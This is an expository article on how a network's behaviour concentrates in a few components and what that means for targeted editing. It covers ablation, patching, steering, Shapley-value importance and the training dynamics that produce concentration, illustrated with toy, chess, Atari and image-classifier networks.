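# Concentration of Behaviour in a Few Network Components and the Limits of Targeted Editing

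## What the parts of a network are and what it means to edit them

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple parts. Training adjusts the numbers inside those parts, often millions or billions of them, in small steps until the function does its task well. In many trained networks, a small share of the parts accounts for most of the performance, and removing most of the others reduces it only slightly. *Concentration* is the degree to which performance depends on a small share of the parts.

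Concentration matters to anyone who wants to change one property of a finished model, such as a wrong fact or a reckless style of play, without retraining it. The obvious approach is a *targeted edit*, which means finding the few *components* (separable parts of the network) behind that property and altering only them. Whether this works depends on what else those components do, because editing a component that affects several behaviours can cause *side effects*, which are changes to behaviour the editor wanted to leave alone.

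### The components

A toy network for noughts and crosses is enough to show the main ideas. The squares are numbered 1 to 9, from left to right and top to bottom. The network receives one number for each square: 1 if it holds the player's own piece, −1 if it holds the opponent's, and 0 if it is empty. Two neurons sit between this input and the output. A *neuron* multiplies each input by a number called a *weight*, adds the results and a constant called the *bias*, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is the neuron's *activation*.

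The first neuron, which we call the win neuron, has a weight of 1 on squares 1 and 2 and a bias of −1. It outputs 1 when the player holds both squares and 0 otherwise. The block neuron has weights of −1 on squares 4 and 5 and the same bias, so it outputs 1 when the opponent holds both. A weight of 3 connects the win neuron to the score for square 3, and a weight of 2 connects the block neuron to the score for square 6. All other weights are zero.

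Neurons that work side by side form a *layer*, and real networks stack many layers. A convolutional network applies the same small grid of weights, typically three by three, at every place on the board. The resulting map, with one number per square, is a *channel*. Removing a channel therefore removes one pattern detector everywhere on the board.

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are wired differently. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess version in which each of the 64 squares is a separate unit of input with its own list of numbers, called the *residual stream*. Every layer computes something from this list and adds the result back, so the final list is the input plus the sum of all the layers' contributions. Two kinds of block make these contributions. An *attention head* moves information between squares. For each square, it calculates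 how relevant every other square is and copies over a mixture weighted by relevance. A feed-forward block consists of neurons and processes each square separately. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess engine. That network has 15 layers, 360 heads and 109 million parameters (weights and biases). Some large language models also have *experts*, which are alternative feed-forward blocks within one layer. A small router activates a few of them for each word.

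### From scores to a move

Suppose the player holds squares 1 and 2, the opponent holds 4 and 5, and it is the player's turn. Both neurons output 1. Square 3, which wins, gets a score of 3; square 6, which blocks the opponent, gets 2; squares 7, 8 and 9 get 0. These raw scores are the *logits*. The network turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all legal moves. The win gets 66%, the block 24% and each of the other moves 3%. This set of probabilities is the *policy*. A program can play the most probable move or draw one at random according to these probabilities.

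Many game networks have a second output, the *value head*, which estimates who will win from the current position. A move can also be chosen with this output, by trying each legal move and taking the one that leads to the best estimate. Engines such as Leela add a tree search. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), the policy guides which moves the search explores, the value head scores the positions the search reaches, and the engine plays the move that the search visited most often.

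### Ablation, patching, steering and weight edits

*Ablation* switches a component off. The weights stay the same, so the next ordinary run produces the old policy again. If we force the win neuron's output to 0 in the position above, the logit of square 3 drops from 3 to 0. The probability of blocking rises from 24% to 65%, although the logit of blocking doesn't change, and every other move gets 9%. A move's logit does not depend on what happens to the alternatives, which is a good reason to measure in logits, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) does.

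Replacing a neuron's output with zero is not always neutral. If the neuron normally outputs about 5, a zero pushes the later layers into a state that training never produced. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) compares the usual substitutes, including the component's average activation (mean ablation) and its activations on other inputs chosen at random (resample ablation). The choice of substitute can change how important a component appears.

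*Activation patching* is more selective than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on a similar input, overwrites one activation with the saved one, and observes how the output changes. For chess, the two inputs can be boards that differ by a single piece. In the toy network, the win neuron outputs 0 when the player's piece is removed from square 2, and copying that 0 into the run on the original board has the same effect as the ablation. In a large network the two effects would usually differ, because the copied activation still carries what the two boards have in common.

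Copying from the altered board into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. If two identical win neurons each add 3 to the logit of square 3, switching one off still leaves square 3 ahead by 3 to 2, so neither neuron looks necessary. Yet activating either one on the altered board is enough to put square 3 back on top. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that redundancy produces this disagreement between the two tests. Ablation alone can therefore miss a component that matters.

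Ablation and patching are mostly used for diagnosis, while *steering* is used to control behaviour. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the operation as x + αv, where x is the activation, v is the added vector and α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over inputs that show the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over inputs that show the opposite. For example, to make the toy player more cautious, so that it blocks before it wins, we can add 1 to the block neuron's output. In the example position, this raises the logit of square 6 to 4, and the network blocks with a probability of 70%.

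A *permanent weight change* can have the same effect. Raising the weight between the block neuron and square 6 from 2 to 4 again gives a policy of 70% for the block in the example position. But the steering vector acts in every position, whether or not there is a threat, while the larger weight has an effect only when the block neuron is active. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes this difference in general terms: steering changes only a bias, while a weight edit changes the numbers that multiply the input. For large models, an optimiser searches for the new weights, usually with one term that rewards the new behaviour and another that penalises departures from the old model on other inputs. The editor restricts the search to chosen components.

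Another diagnostic tool, the *logit lens*, needs a network with several layers. It feeds the residual stream after an intermediate layer straight to the policy head, which gives the policy the network would have if it stopped there. Sandmann and colleagues point out that this amounts to a zero ablation of all later blocks. When they let the policies of Leela's successive layers play one another, playing strength rose with depth, so the readings are not noise. Litman notes that the lens picks up only information that is already in the form the policy head reads.

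### Three tests of an edit

Researchers who edit language models test whether an edit works on the target case (*efficacy* or *reliability*), carries over to similar cases (*generalization*) and leaves other behaviour alone (*locality* or *specificity*). Mitchell (2022), in *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, illustrates these tests with a model that still names Theresa May as the British prime minister after Boris Johnson has taken over. After a good edit, the model answers "Boris Johnson" to the original question and to "Who is the UK PM?", and its answer about Lionel Messi's football club stays the same. An edit that makes the model answer "Boris Johnson" to every question passes the first two tests but fails the third. According to Mitchell, failures in practice occur near the boundary of what the edit should change, for example when someone asks about the deputy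 prime minister.

We can run the same tests on the toy edits. The second test position is an empty board, where there is nothing to block. In the third, the opponent holds squares 7 and 8 and the player holds 2 and 4, so a cautious player should block on square 9.

| Intervention | Example position: win / block | Empty board: square 6 | Bottom-row threat: block on 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 24% | 11% | 20% |
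| Win neuron ablated | 9% / 65% | 11% | 20% |
| Steering, +1 on the block neuron | 26% / 70% | 48% | 9% |
| Weight raised from 2 to 4 | 26% / 70% | 11% | 20% |

All three interventions succeed on the target case. None generalizes to the bottom row, because neither neuron responds to it. Steering makes play there worse. It also fails on locality, because on an empty board it makes the network play square 6 almost half the time when there is no reason to.

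Real editing methods show a similar tension. *ALOE* (2026) scores locality on a scale where 1 means that unrelated answers stay as they were. On one open language model, edits made with the weight-editing method ROME carried over to rephrased questions, but locality was 0.20 or lower. The paper's own method kept locality above 0.98, but its edits carried over to only 22% to 47% of rephrased questions. These scores are open to dispute. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that the usual locality tests are inadequate, partly because they assume a single fixed answer where a language model can reply in many ways.

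### Measuring the quality of play

The cautious toy player shows why these tests are not enough. Its edit did what the editor asked, but the new favourite move is a mistake because it passes up an immediate win and allows a draw if the opponent replies correctly. So researchers also need to measure *decision quality*, or how good the model's choices are.

The simplest is the *win rate* against a fixed opponent, or the average score with draws counting half. The *Elo rating* puts such scores on a common scale. In the standard formula, which the Irish Chess Union gives in ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae*, a player's expected score in one game is

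E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, D is −200 and E is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76. The official table of the world chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same figure. After each game the rating moves in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score.

Inverting the formula converts a match score into a rating gap. An edited model that scores 45% against its original is about 35 rating points weaker. Establishing a gap this small takes many games, because over 100 games without draws the standard error of the score is 5 percentage points, as large as the shortfall from 50%.

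Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents and on search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network whose Lichess rating was 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. In their internal tournament, Leela's policy network alone reached 2292, while Leela with 400 simulations of tree search reached 2858. At that gap, the version with search should score about 96% of the points against the version without it. A search that strong could hide an edit's damage or benefit. Jenner and colleagues study the policy network with search switched off.

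*Puzzle accuracy* is the share of chess puzzles that a model solves. Lichess extracts the puzzles from real games, checks them with the engine Stockfish, and rates their difficulty by treating every attempt as a rated game. Ruoss and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if the model finds the whole sequence of moves. The measure favours sharp tactical positions, and models with similar Elo ratings can differ in puzzle accuracy. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network and Leela's policy network were within ten Elo points of each other in the tournament, but solved 95.4% and 88.6% of the puzzles respectively.

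*Engine agreement* compares the model's moves with those of a strong engine. The strict version counts how often the two pick the same move, so it counts an equally good alternative as a miss. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) instead accepts any of Stockfish's top few moves. Another option is Kendall's tau, a correlation between the model's and the engine's rankings of all legal moves, which runs from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). Engines also score positions in hundredths of a pawn, which makes it possible to measure the size of each mistake. In the conversion that Ruoss and colleagues use, a one-pawn advantage corresponds to a win percentage of 59%.

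### Why games

These measures all depend on features of chess that ordinary language lacks. The rules are fixed, the legal moves can be listed, and the true state of the board is known at every step. A researcher can move one piece and know exactly what has changed. Most importantly, a strong engine can judge any position. Chess therefore lets researchers check whether an edit is correct and not merely plausible, as Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) put it in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They expect many of the mechanisms they study to apply beyond chess because their model is an ordinary language-model transformer trained on lists of moves, but this shared design doesn't show how far any particular result transfers.

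Stockfish, the chess engine used as the referee, also needs to examine enough positions. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) rates it at 1978 with a limit of 10 positions per move and at 2838 with a limit of 3,000. The same work uses a limit of a million positions when Stockfish judges moves.

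## Measuring how much each component matters

The simplest way to measure a component's importance is to ablate it, record how far performance falls, and restore it before moving on to the next one. This takes only one test per component, but it fails when components share a job.

Suppose that neurons A and B can each do a job alone. Removing either one doesn't affect performance, because the other still does the job. A researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that both are useless, yet the network fails at the job when both are removed. Real networks contain such backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed three attention heads from the language model GPT-2-small, and the correct answer's 2.57-logit lead shrank by only 0.28 because other heads took over. Gong, Lu and colleagues also prove that tests of single components in the intact network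 can fail to distinguish an inactive backup from a component that does nothing.

Ablating components one at a time can also overstate their importance. If a task requires both A and B, removing either one reduces performance from 1 to 0, so the two losses add up to 2 even though the most that can be lost is 1.

### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in the 1950s, divides the result of a joint effort among the participants. For a network, imagine switching on the components one after another. A component's Shapley value is the change in performance at the moment it comes on, averaged over all possible orders:

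φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

Here n is the number of components and the sum runs over all n! orders. S is the set of components that are already on when component i is turned on, and V(S) is the performance with only the components in S on.

Neurons A and B can be added in two orders. In either order, the first neuron added raises performance from 0 to 1 and the second leaves it at 1. Each neuron comes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is (1 + 0)/2, or one half.

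*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties of Shapley values, which are the only way of dividing the total among components that has all four. The values add up to the performance of the whole group. Components that contribute equally to every set get equal values, and a component that never changes performance gets zero. If performance is the sum of two scores, a component's value is the sum of its values for each score.

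A Shapley value doesn't show how components work together. If a task needs both A and B, each gets one half, just as when either alone is enough. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, separate these cases with an interaction term, which is the pair's joint contribution minus what each component contributes when the other is missing. A negative result means the two overlap, and a positive one means they contribute more together than separately.

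| | Either neuron is enough | The job needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 |

An exact calculation requires testing the network with every possible set of components, which takes 2^n tests, or 524,288 for 19 components and more than a billion for 30. Researchers therefore sample random orders of the components. For each order, they start from the intact network and remove the components one by one, without putting any back. The drop in performance at each removal is one estimate of that component's value. With A and B, an order that removes A first gives 0 for A and 1 for B. Averaging the drops over many random orders gives an unbiased estimate, and quadrupling the number of orders halves its typical error.

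Sampling still takes a lot of computation for large networks. Dixit and colleagues needed almost nine days on one graphics processor to run 1,000 removal orders for the 256 experts of the language model Mixtral. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used two shortcuts, each of which cut the time roughly tenfold. They stopped working through an order once performance had collapsed, since further removals could hardly change it, and they stopped sampling a component once it was clear whether it was among the most important.

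### Lesions in a Space Invaders network

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single and combined ablations, which they call lesions, on a network small enough to examine completely. It plays the Atari game Space Invaders with 19 neurons and 51 links. Twelve input neurons receive a compressed description of two game frames, and six output neurons stand for the six possible actions. An evolutionary algorithm built the network by varying its neurons, links and weights and keeping the best players. Its mean score was 337, compared with 148 for random play and 129 for the same network with its weights shuffled. It had learned something but was still a weak player, since humans average 1,652.

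They lesioned a link by stopping it from passing on its signal, and a neuron by cutting all its links. They tested every neuron and link alone, with 512 trials of 16 games each. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which covered about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

Judged by single lesions, the most important neurons were two inputs, numbered −1 and −9. Removing neuron 0 had almost no effect, but cutting the link from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other link. This looks contradictory, because removing neuron 0 also removes that link, along with the neuron's ten others, yet it did less harm.

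The combined lesions gave a different ranking. Neuron 0 now came first, and most of its importance came from its link to itself. Cutting the link from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 had changed almost nothing on its own, but that link now received a large negative value, meaning the network played better on average without it.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 excites it and its link to itself inhibits it, so in the intact network another output is usually stronger. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut only the self-link, the excitation from input −4 made "no action" the strongest output, and the player stood idle and got shot. When they also cut the link from input −4, neuron 0 lost that excitation and the score recovered. Removing the whole neuron did no harm because it cut both links.

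The signs can be explained by a small calculation that considers only these two links and counts normal play as 1 and standing idle as 0. Adding the self-link raises performance from 0 to 1 when the link from −4 is present and changes nothing when that link is absent, so the self-link's value is one half, the average of the two cases. Adding the link from −4 lowers performance from 1 to 0 when the self-link is absent and changes nothing when the self-link is present, so the value of the link from −4 is minus one half.

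In this simplified version the two values cancel, so neuron 0 as a whole has a value of zero. It must therefore rank first among the neurons because of combinations in which other neurons are missing too. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the ranking to the self-link but don't trace those combinations, so their explanation is more complete for the links than for the neuron.

They also checked the single-lesion ranking against how much each lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that changed the correlations more also hurt the score more, but the Shapley values showed no such relationship. A researcher who relied on this check would have become more confident in a ranking that missed neuron 0.

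The Shapley ranking is not always the right one. For someone who plans to remove neuron 0 and change nothing else, the single lesion correctly measures the effect of that edit, whereas Shapley values average over many badly damaged networks that nobody would use. Shapley values are more helpful to someone who wants to know which neurons contribute to the behaviour, or who might weaken part of a neuron and leave the rest. Fakhar and Hilgetag also point out that the arrangement is inefficient, since evolution could have deleted the link from −4 instead. How often larger networks contain such arrangements is an open question.

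### A few influential filters in image networks

Ghorbani and Zou applied Shapley values to a much larger network, the image classifier Inception-v3. The components were its 17,216 filters, each of which produces one channel. Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20, about 0.1% of the filters, cut it to 8%. Removing 20 filters at random had no effect.

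This was early evidence of strong concentration. It shows that the network needs these filters, but not that the filters could classify images on their own. Many of the 100 most important filters are in early layers, where they detect simple features such as colour and texture, so damaging them affects everything that later layers compute.

### Whether interpretable neurons matter more

Calculating Shapley values is costly, so it would be convenient if important neurons were easy to recognise. Researchers have often studied neurons that respond to one kind of image, such as cats, partly because their role seems clear. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, a study from the AI company DeepMind, tested whether such neurons matter more than others. They measured selectivity as

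(m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and r is its average over all other classes. A neuron with averages of 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. One that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0.

In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) removed neurons or channels one at a time. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage caused by removal was only 0.095. In networks that classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less, mostly because of the early layers. They wrote that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with a confusing pattern of activity.

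This finding comes from single ablations, and redundancy can hide the importance of selective neurons just as it hides the importance of A and B. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes work that reproduced the result with single ablations but reached the opposite conclusion by removing neurons cumulatively. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) adds that a network trained with a neuron in place may depend on it even if the network never needed that kind of neuron. Leavitt and Morcos therefore discouraged selectivity during training instead of deleting selective neurons afterwards, and in follow-up work found that less selective networks performed better on corrupted images. The 2018 result is still a good reason not to assume that a readable neuron is important, but it is weaker evidence that selective neurons are unimportant as a group.

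Morcos and colleagues also removed more and more neurons in random order. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images also lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst.

Morcos and colleagues expected memorising networks to be more fragile under random removal because they have to use more of their capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit something the network needs. A network that depends on a few neurons may instead survive many random removals and then collapse when one of those few is removed, so fragility under random removal is not evidence of greater concentration. Measuring concentration requires removing components in order of importance, or looking at how unequal their contributions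 are.

### An index of distributed computation

Dixit and colleagues condense a whole set of Shapley values into one number, the *index of distributed computation*. They square each component's contribution c and divide it by the sum of all the squares, which gives shares p that add up to 1. The index D is the entropy of these shares divided by its largest possible value:

D = −Σ p log p / log N,

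where N is the number of components. D is 1 when all components contribute equally and 0 when a single component does everything.

In a layer of four neurons that each contribute 0.25, every share is one quarter and D is 1. If one neuron instead contributes 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each, the squared contributions are 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, so the large neuron's share is about 94% and each small one's is about 2%. The entropy of these shares is 0.28 with natural logarithms, and dividing by log 4, or 1.39, gives a D of 0.20.

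Squaring the contributions has a large effect on the index. If the shares were computed from the unsquared contributions, the same lopsided layer would have an index of 0.68. Squaring also removes the sign, so a harmful neuron counts as much as an equally strong helpful one.

Comparing D between networks of different sizes also requires care, because adding idle neurons lowers D even when the active neurons stay the same. If four neurons contribute equally in a layer of 16 and the other 12 contribute nothing, D is log 4 / log 16, or 0.5, but if the layer had only those four neurons, D would be 1.

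Dixit and colleagues used the index to compare networks trained with and without a penalty on large weights, and to compare tasks within one network. Among the handwritten digits, D was highest for recognising a 9 and lowest for recognising a 1, which is little more than a straight line.

### What replaces the missing component

All these measurements depend on whether the researcher replaces a component's output with zero, its average or its activation on another input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into an average and a variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation.

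Zero is a poor substitute for the output of a neuron that is always active, but the average can be a poor one too. A neuron might output 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth. Its average is 1, which it never outputs, while 0 is correct most of the time. Such differences between neurons may explain why researchers disagree about the better default. Ghorbani and Zou used the average to preserve the typical signal. Morcos and colleagues found that the average did significantly more damage than zero in their CIFAR-10 networks, and used zero.

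Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can damage a model's performance. The replacement deletes information about the input, which is the damage researchers want to measure. It can also pass false information to later layers, for example by making one input look like another, which Li and Janson call *spoofing*. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that harms the model least. This constant carries no information about the particular input, so any additional damage from another ablation that also ignores the input must come from spoofing.

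Li and Janson tested the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2-small on sentences that the model should complete with the right name. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 18% as much as using an activation from a random input, and 33% as much as using the average. Most of a typical component's apparent importance therefore came from the choice of replacement value. This choice also changed how the components ranked. The rank correlation with activation patching, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names, was 0.59 for zero ablation and 0.91 for the best constant.

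The choice between zero and mean ablation often matters less when a few components clearly dominate a behaviour. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five attention heads from the language model Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Performance on general tasks fell by about 1% with either method. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of removing the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical rule in each of seven language models. With either method, this hurt grammatical judgement more on average than removing random units did.

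The choice of replacement value matters much more when a researcher keeps a few components and replaces all the others than when the researcher replaces only those few. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) tested both on a small language model, using the components that contributed most to each predicted word. Replacing those components changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zero, 74% with the average and 75% with activations from other inputs. Keeping only those components preserved the prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases respectively. The higher figure for zero has little to do with the chosen components. Much of what the model computes works against the predicted word, and setting everything else to zero removes that opposition.

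### Which behaviour to measure

A component's importance also depends on the test positions. In the toy network for noughts and crosses, ablating the win neuron matters only when the player holds squares 1 and 2, so its average importance over many random positions would be small.

Ghorbani and Zou found similar differences in Inception-v3. They set aside the 20% of filters that mattered most for overall accuracy and looked for filters that mattered for one class, such as zebras or carousels. Removing 40 of these sharply reduced recognition of that class and left overall accuracy intact. They also ranked all filters by how much they helped an attacker who alters images slightly to fool the network. The rank correlation between this ranking and the one for ordinary accuracy was only 0.3. Removing the 16 filters most useful to the attacker cut the success of the original attack from nearly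 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 74% to 67%. The success rate of attacks built on other networks, which had played no part in the ranking, also fell by 37% on average. A new attack designed for the altered network could still succeed.

The scale of measurement matters too. Logits work well for the toy network, but many transformers divide the final residual stream by its size before calculating them. Oskin notes that removing components shrinks the stream, so this division raises all the logits together and can hide the damage. Oskin therefore measures the margin, which is the logit of the predicted word minus the highest logit of any other word. In some models, up to 45% of cases showed a removal helping by one measure and hurting by the other.

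Even when every component's contribution is known, the number of important components depends on how the researcher adds the contributions up. Suppose two components contribute 6 and 3 to a logit, and 100 others contribute 0.1 each, half of them positive and half negative. The net total is 9, and the two large components are enough to exceed 90% of it. The absolute total, which ignores signs, is 19, and reaching 90% of it takes 83 components. In Oskin's model, which has 46,080 components, the median prediction needed 53 components by the net total and 23,971 by the absolute total.

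The smaller count assumes that the remaining contributions can safely cancel, which addition alone cannot establish, so Oskin tested it by intervention. Removing a median of 13 components was enough to change a prediction. A search that was given the right word found sets, with a median size of eight, that could still produce it when Oskin set all other components at that position in the text to zero. Eight random components never did. Oskin then repeated the search from a random starting set. Where both searches succeeded, about a fifth of the pairs of sets had no component in common, so the successful sets were not unique.

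## Why training gives a few components most of the work

A network starts training with many similar components, and the usual measure of error depends only on the output, not on which components produce it. Concentration must therefore come from how the weights grow or from penalties that the designer adds to the error.

Most networks learn by *gradient descent*. The training program calculates how much a slight change in each weight would change the error (the *gradient*), then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The *learning rate* sets the size of the step.

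### A race between parallel paths

A path through the network can be modelled as a chain of L weights that multiply the input one after another. If every weight equals a, the strength of the path is w = a^L. Several such paths add up to the output, which should equal 1, so the error e is 1 minus the sum of their strengths. Training minimises e²/2.

A small change in one weight changes w by a^(L−1) times as much, because the other L − 1 weights multiply it. Gradient descent with very small steps therefore gives da/dt = a^(L−1) e. All L weights grow at once, so

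dw/dt = L × a^(L−1) × a^(L−1) e = L w^(2−2/L) e.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived this equation in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for linear networks, whose neurons output their weighted sums unchanged. The equation assumes that the weights in a path are equal. This assumption is mild because the difference between the squares of any two weights in the same path stays constant during training. If two weights start at 0.1 and 0.2 and the smaller grows to 1, the larger grows to only 1.015.

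Now let two identical paths start with strengths of 0.02 and 0.01. With L = 2 the equation becomes dw/dt = 2we. Both paths grow by the same percentage at every moment, so they keep their ratio of 2:1 and end at 0.67 and 0.33.

With L = 3, the stronger path also grows faster in percentage terms. Here da/dt = a²e, which means that 1/a falls at the rate e in both paths and the difference between the two values of 1/a never changes. They start at 3.68 and 4.64, a difference of 0.96. The only strengths that add up to 1 and keep this difference are about 0.88 and 0.12, a ratio of 7:1. Longer paths end further apart:

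| Weights per path | Final strengths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 2:1 |
| 3 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 7:1 |
| 4 | 0.94 and 0.06 | 15:1 |
| 7 | 0.97 and 0.03 | 30:1 |

If both initial strengths are a hundred times smaller, the paths grow for longer and the ratio for L = 3 is about 160:1. Both paths stop growing at the same moment because both rates contain the factor e, and the weaker path stays at the strength it has reached by then.

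A path can also gain an advantage by detecting a pattern that is better aligned with the target. Suppose two paths with L = 2 both start at 0.01, but the second path's pattern is less well aligned, so a strength of w adds only w/2 to the output. If c is the amount that one unit of strength adds, the equation becomes dw/dt = 2cwe, and the second path's percentage growth is always half the first's. When the output reaches 1, the first path has a strength of 0.95 and the second 0.10, so the second supplies only 5% of the output.

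In *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) analysed the race in wide linear networks whose parallel paths share only the input and output. They also trained two-path networks, with 1,000 neurons per layer in each path, to match eight items with their properties. With two layers of weights, the paths divided each feature (a pattern linking inputs to outputs) roughly evenly. The division was already uneven with three or four layers. With seven, each of the strongest features ended up almost entirely in one path, and which one depended on the random starting weights. Simulations with two common types of non-linear neuron, ReLU (used in the toy network) and tanh, showed the same trend.

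The analysis is limited for very large networks because the initial random differences between paths vanish as the layers become infinitely wide, and the paths end up equal. Training also concentrates each feature separately, so different features can end up in different paths. The analysis can therefore explain why few components carry one behaviour, but not why the same component should dominate several.

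An early deficit can also have a lasting effect. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) describes two-path networks in which one path had a temporary deficit early in training. The other path learned more of the feature as a result, and this effect grew as depth increased from 2 to 13.

### Why weight decay favours few paths

*Weight decay*, also known as an L2 penalty, adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the error. When weights multiply one another, this penalty doesn't spread the work over many small weights, as one might expect given how steeply squares rise for large values.

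Suppose a path has two weights, a and b, and strength w = ab. Since (|a| − |b|)² cannot be negative, a² + b² is at least 2|ab|. The minimum of (a² + b²)/2 is therefore |w|, reached when the path is balanced, meaning that a and b have equal magnitude. For a balanced path, a penalty on the squared weights is thus a penalty on |w|. This is an *L1 penalty*, which tends to push small values all the way to zero.

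If two paths are equally useful, this penalty is the same whether one or both are used. It is 1 for a single path with a strength of 1, and also 1 in total for two paths with strengths of 0.5. But if the second path is half as useful, it needs a strength of 2 to have the same effect, which doubles the penalty, so the penalty is lowest when only the first path is used. The penalty is also higher when paths counteract each other. For example, strengths of 1.5 and −0.5 add up to 1 but have a total penalty of 2.

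The same distinction appears during training. With weight decay of size λ, the equation for two weights becomes dw/dt = 2w(ce − λ). Training settles when the best path, with c = 1, stops growing at a small error of e = λ. At that error, a path with c = 1/2 has a negative growth rate and shrinks towards zero, whereas without weight decay it would have kept its strength of 0.10. Two equally useful paths stop changing at the same time and keep their ratio.

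When paths have more than two weights, weight decay favours a single path over several equally useful ones. The least half-sum of squares for a path of L weights with strength w is (L/2)|w|^(2/L). With L = 3, the penalty is 1.5 for one path of strength 1 and 1.89 in total for two paths of strength 0.5. An L1 penalty on the individual weights favours a single path even with L = 2. The least value of |a| + |b| is 2√|w|, which gives 2 for the one path and a total of 2.83 for the two.

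These calculations also apply to ReLU neurons, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

### Penalties in digit classifiers

Dixit and colleagues tested such penalties on networks that classify handwritten digits, each with one hidden layer of 200 neurons. They trained ten networks with an L1 penalty, ten with an L2 penalty and ten with neither, and all reached over 90% accuracy. They then ranked each network's neurons by Shapley value and removed either the top 40 or the bottom 160.

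Without their top 40 neurons, the penalised networks fell to chance level, and the effect was stronger with L1 than with L2. The unpenalised networks still classified about 50% of the digits correctly. Removing the bottom 160 neurons did no harm to the penalised networks and slightly lowered the accuracy of the unpenalised ones.

Removing the bottom 160 leaves only the top 40, so the second result means that 40 neurons were enough in the penalised networks and almost enough in the unpenalised ones. The networks differed mainly in the other 160, which could do about half of the job by themselves without a penalty but almost none of it with one. The penalties therefore removed a partial backup more than they improved the top group.

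The path calculations fit this result. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron lies on paths of two weights. On these paths, the race preserves the starting ratios, an L2 penalty selects only between unequal neurons, and an L1 penalty selects even between equal ones. This is a plausible explanation of the gap between L1 and L2, but the experiment didn't isolate it, and the gap could also depend on how strong each penalty was.

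The networks had more neurons than they needed, since about 50 are enough for this task. When Dixit and colleagues varied the size of the hidden layer, larger networks had a lower index of distributed computation. The index stayed highest in networks trained without a penalty.

They also compared each neuron's Shapley value with the average size of its incoming and outgoing weights. In unpenalised networks of up to about 50 neurons, the correlation was close to zero. It rose in larger unpenalised networks, and it was high at every size in penalised networks, especially those with an L1 penalty. Penalising weights shrinks those that don't reduce the error enough to offset the penalty, so the large weights that remain are more likely to matter. Weight size is therefore not a safe way to identify important neurons without knowing how the network was trained.

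### Why the same neurons serve several tasks

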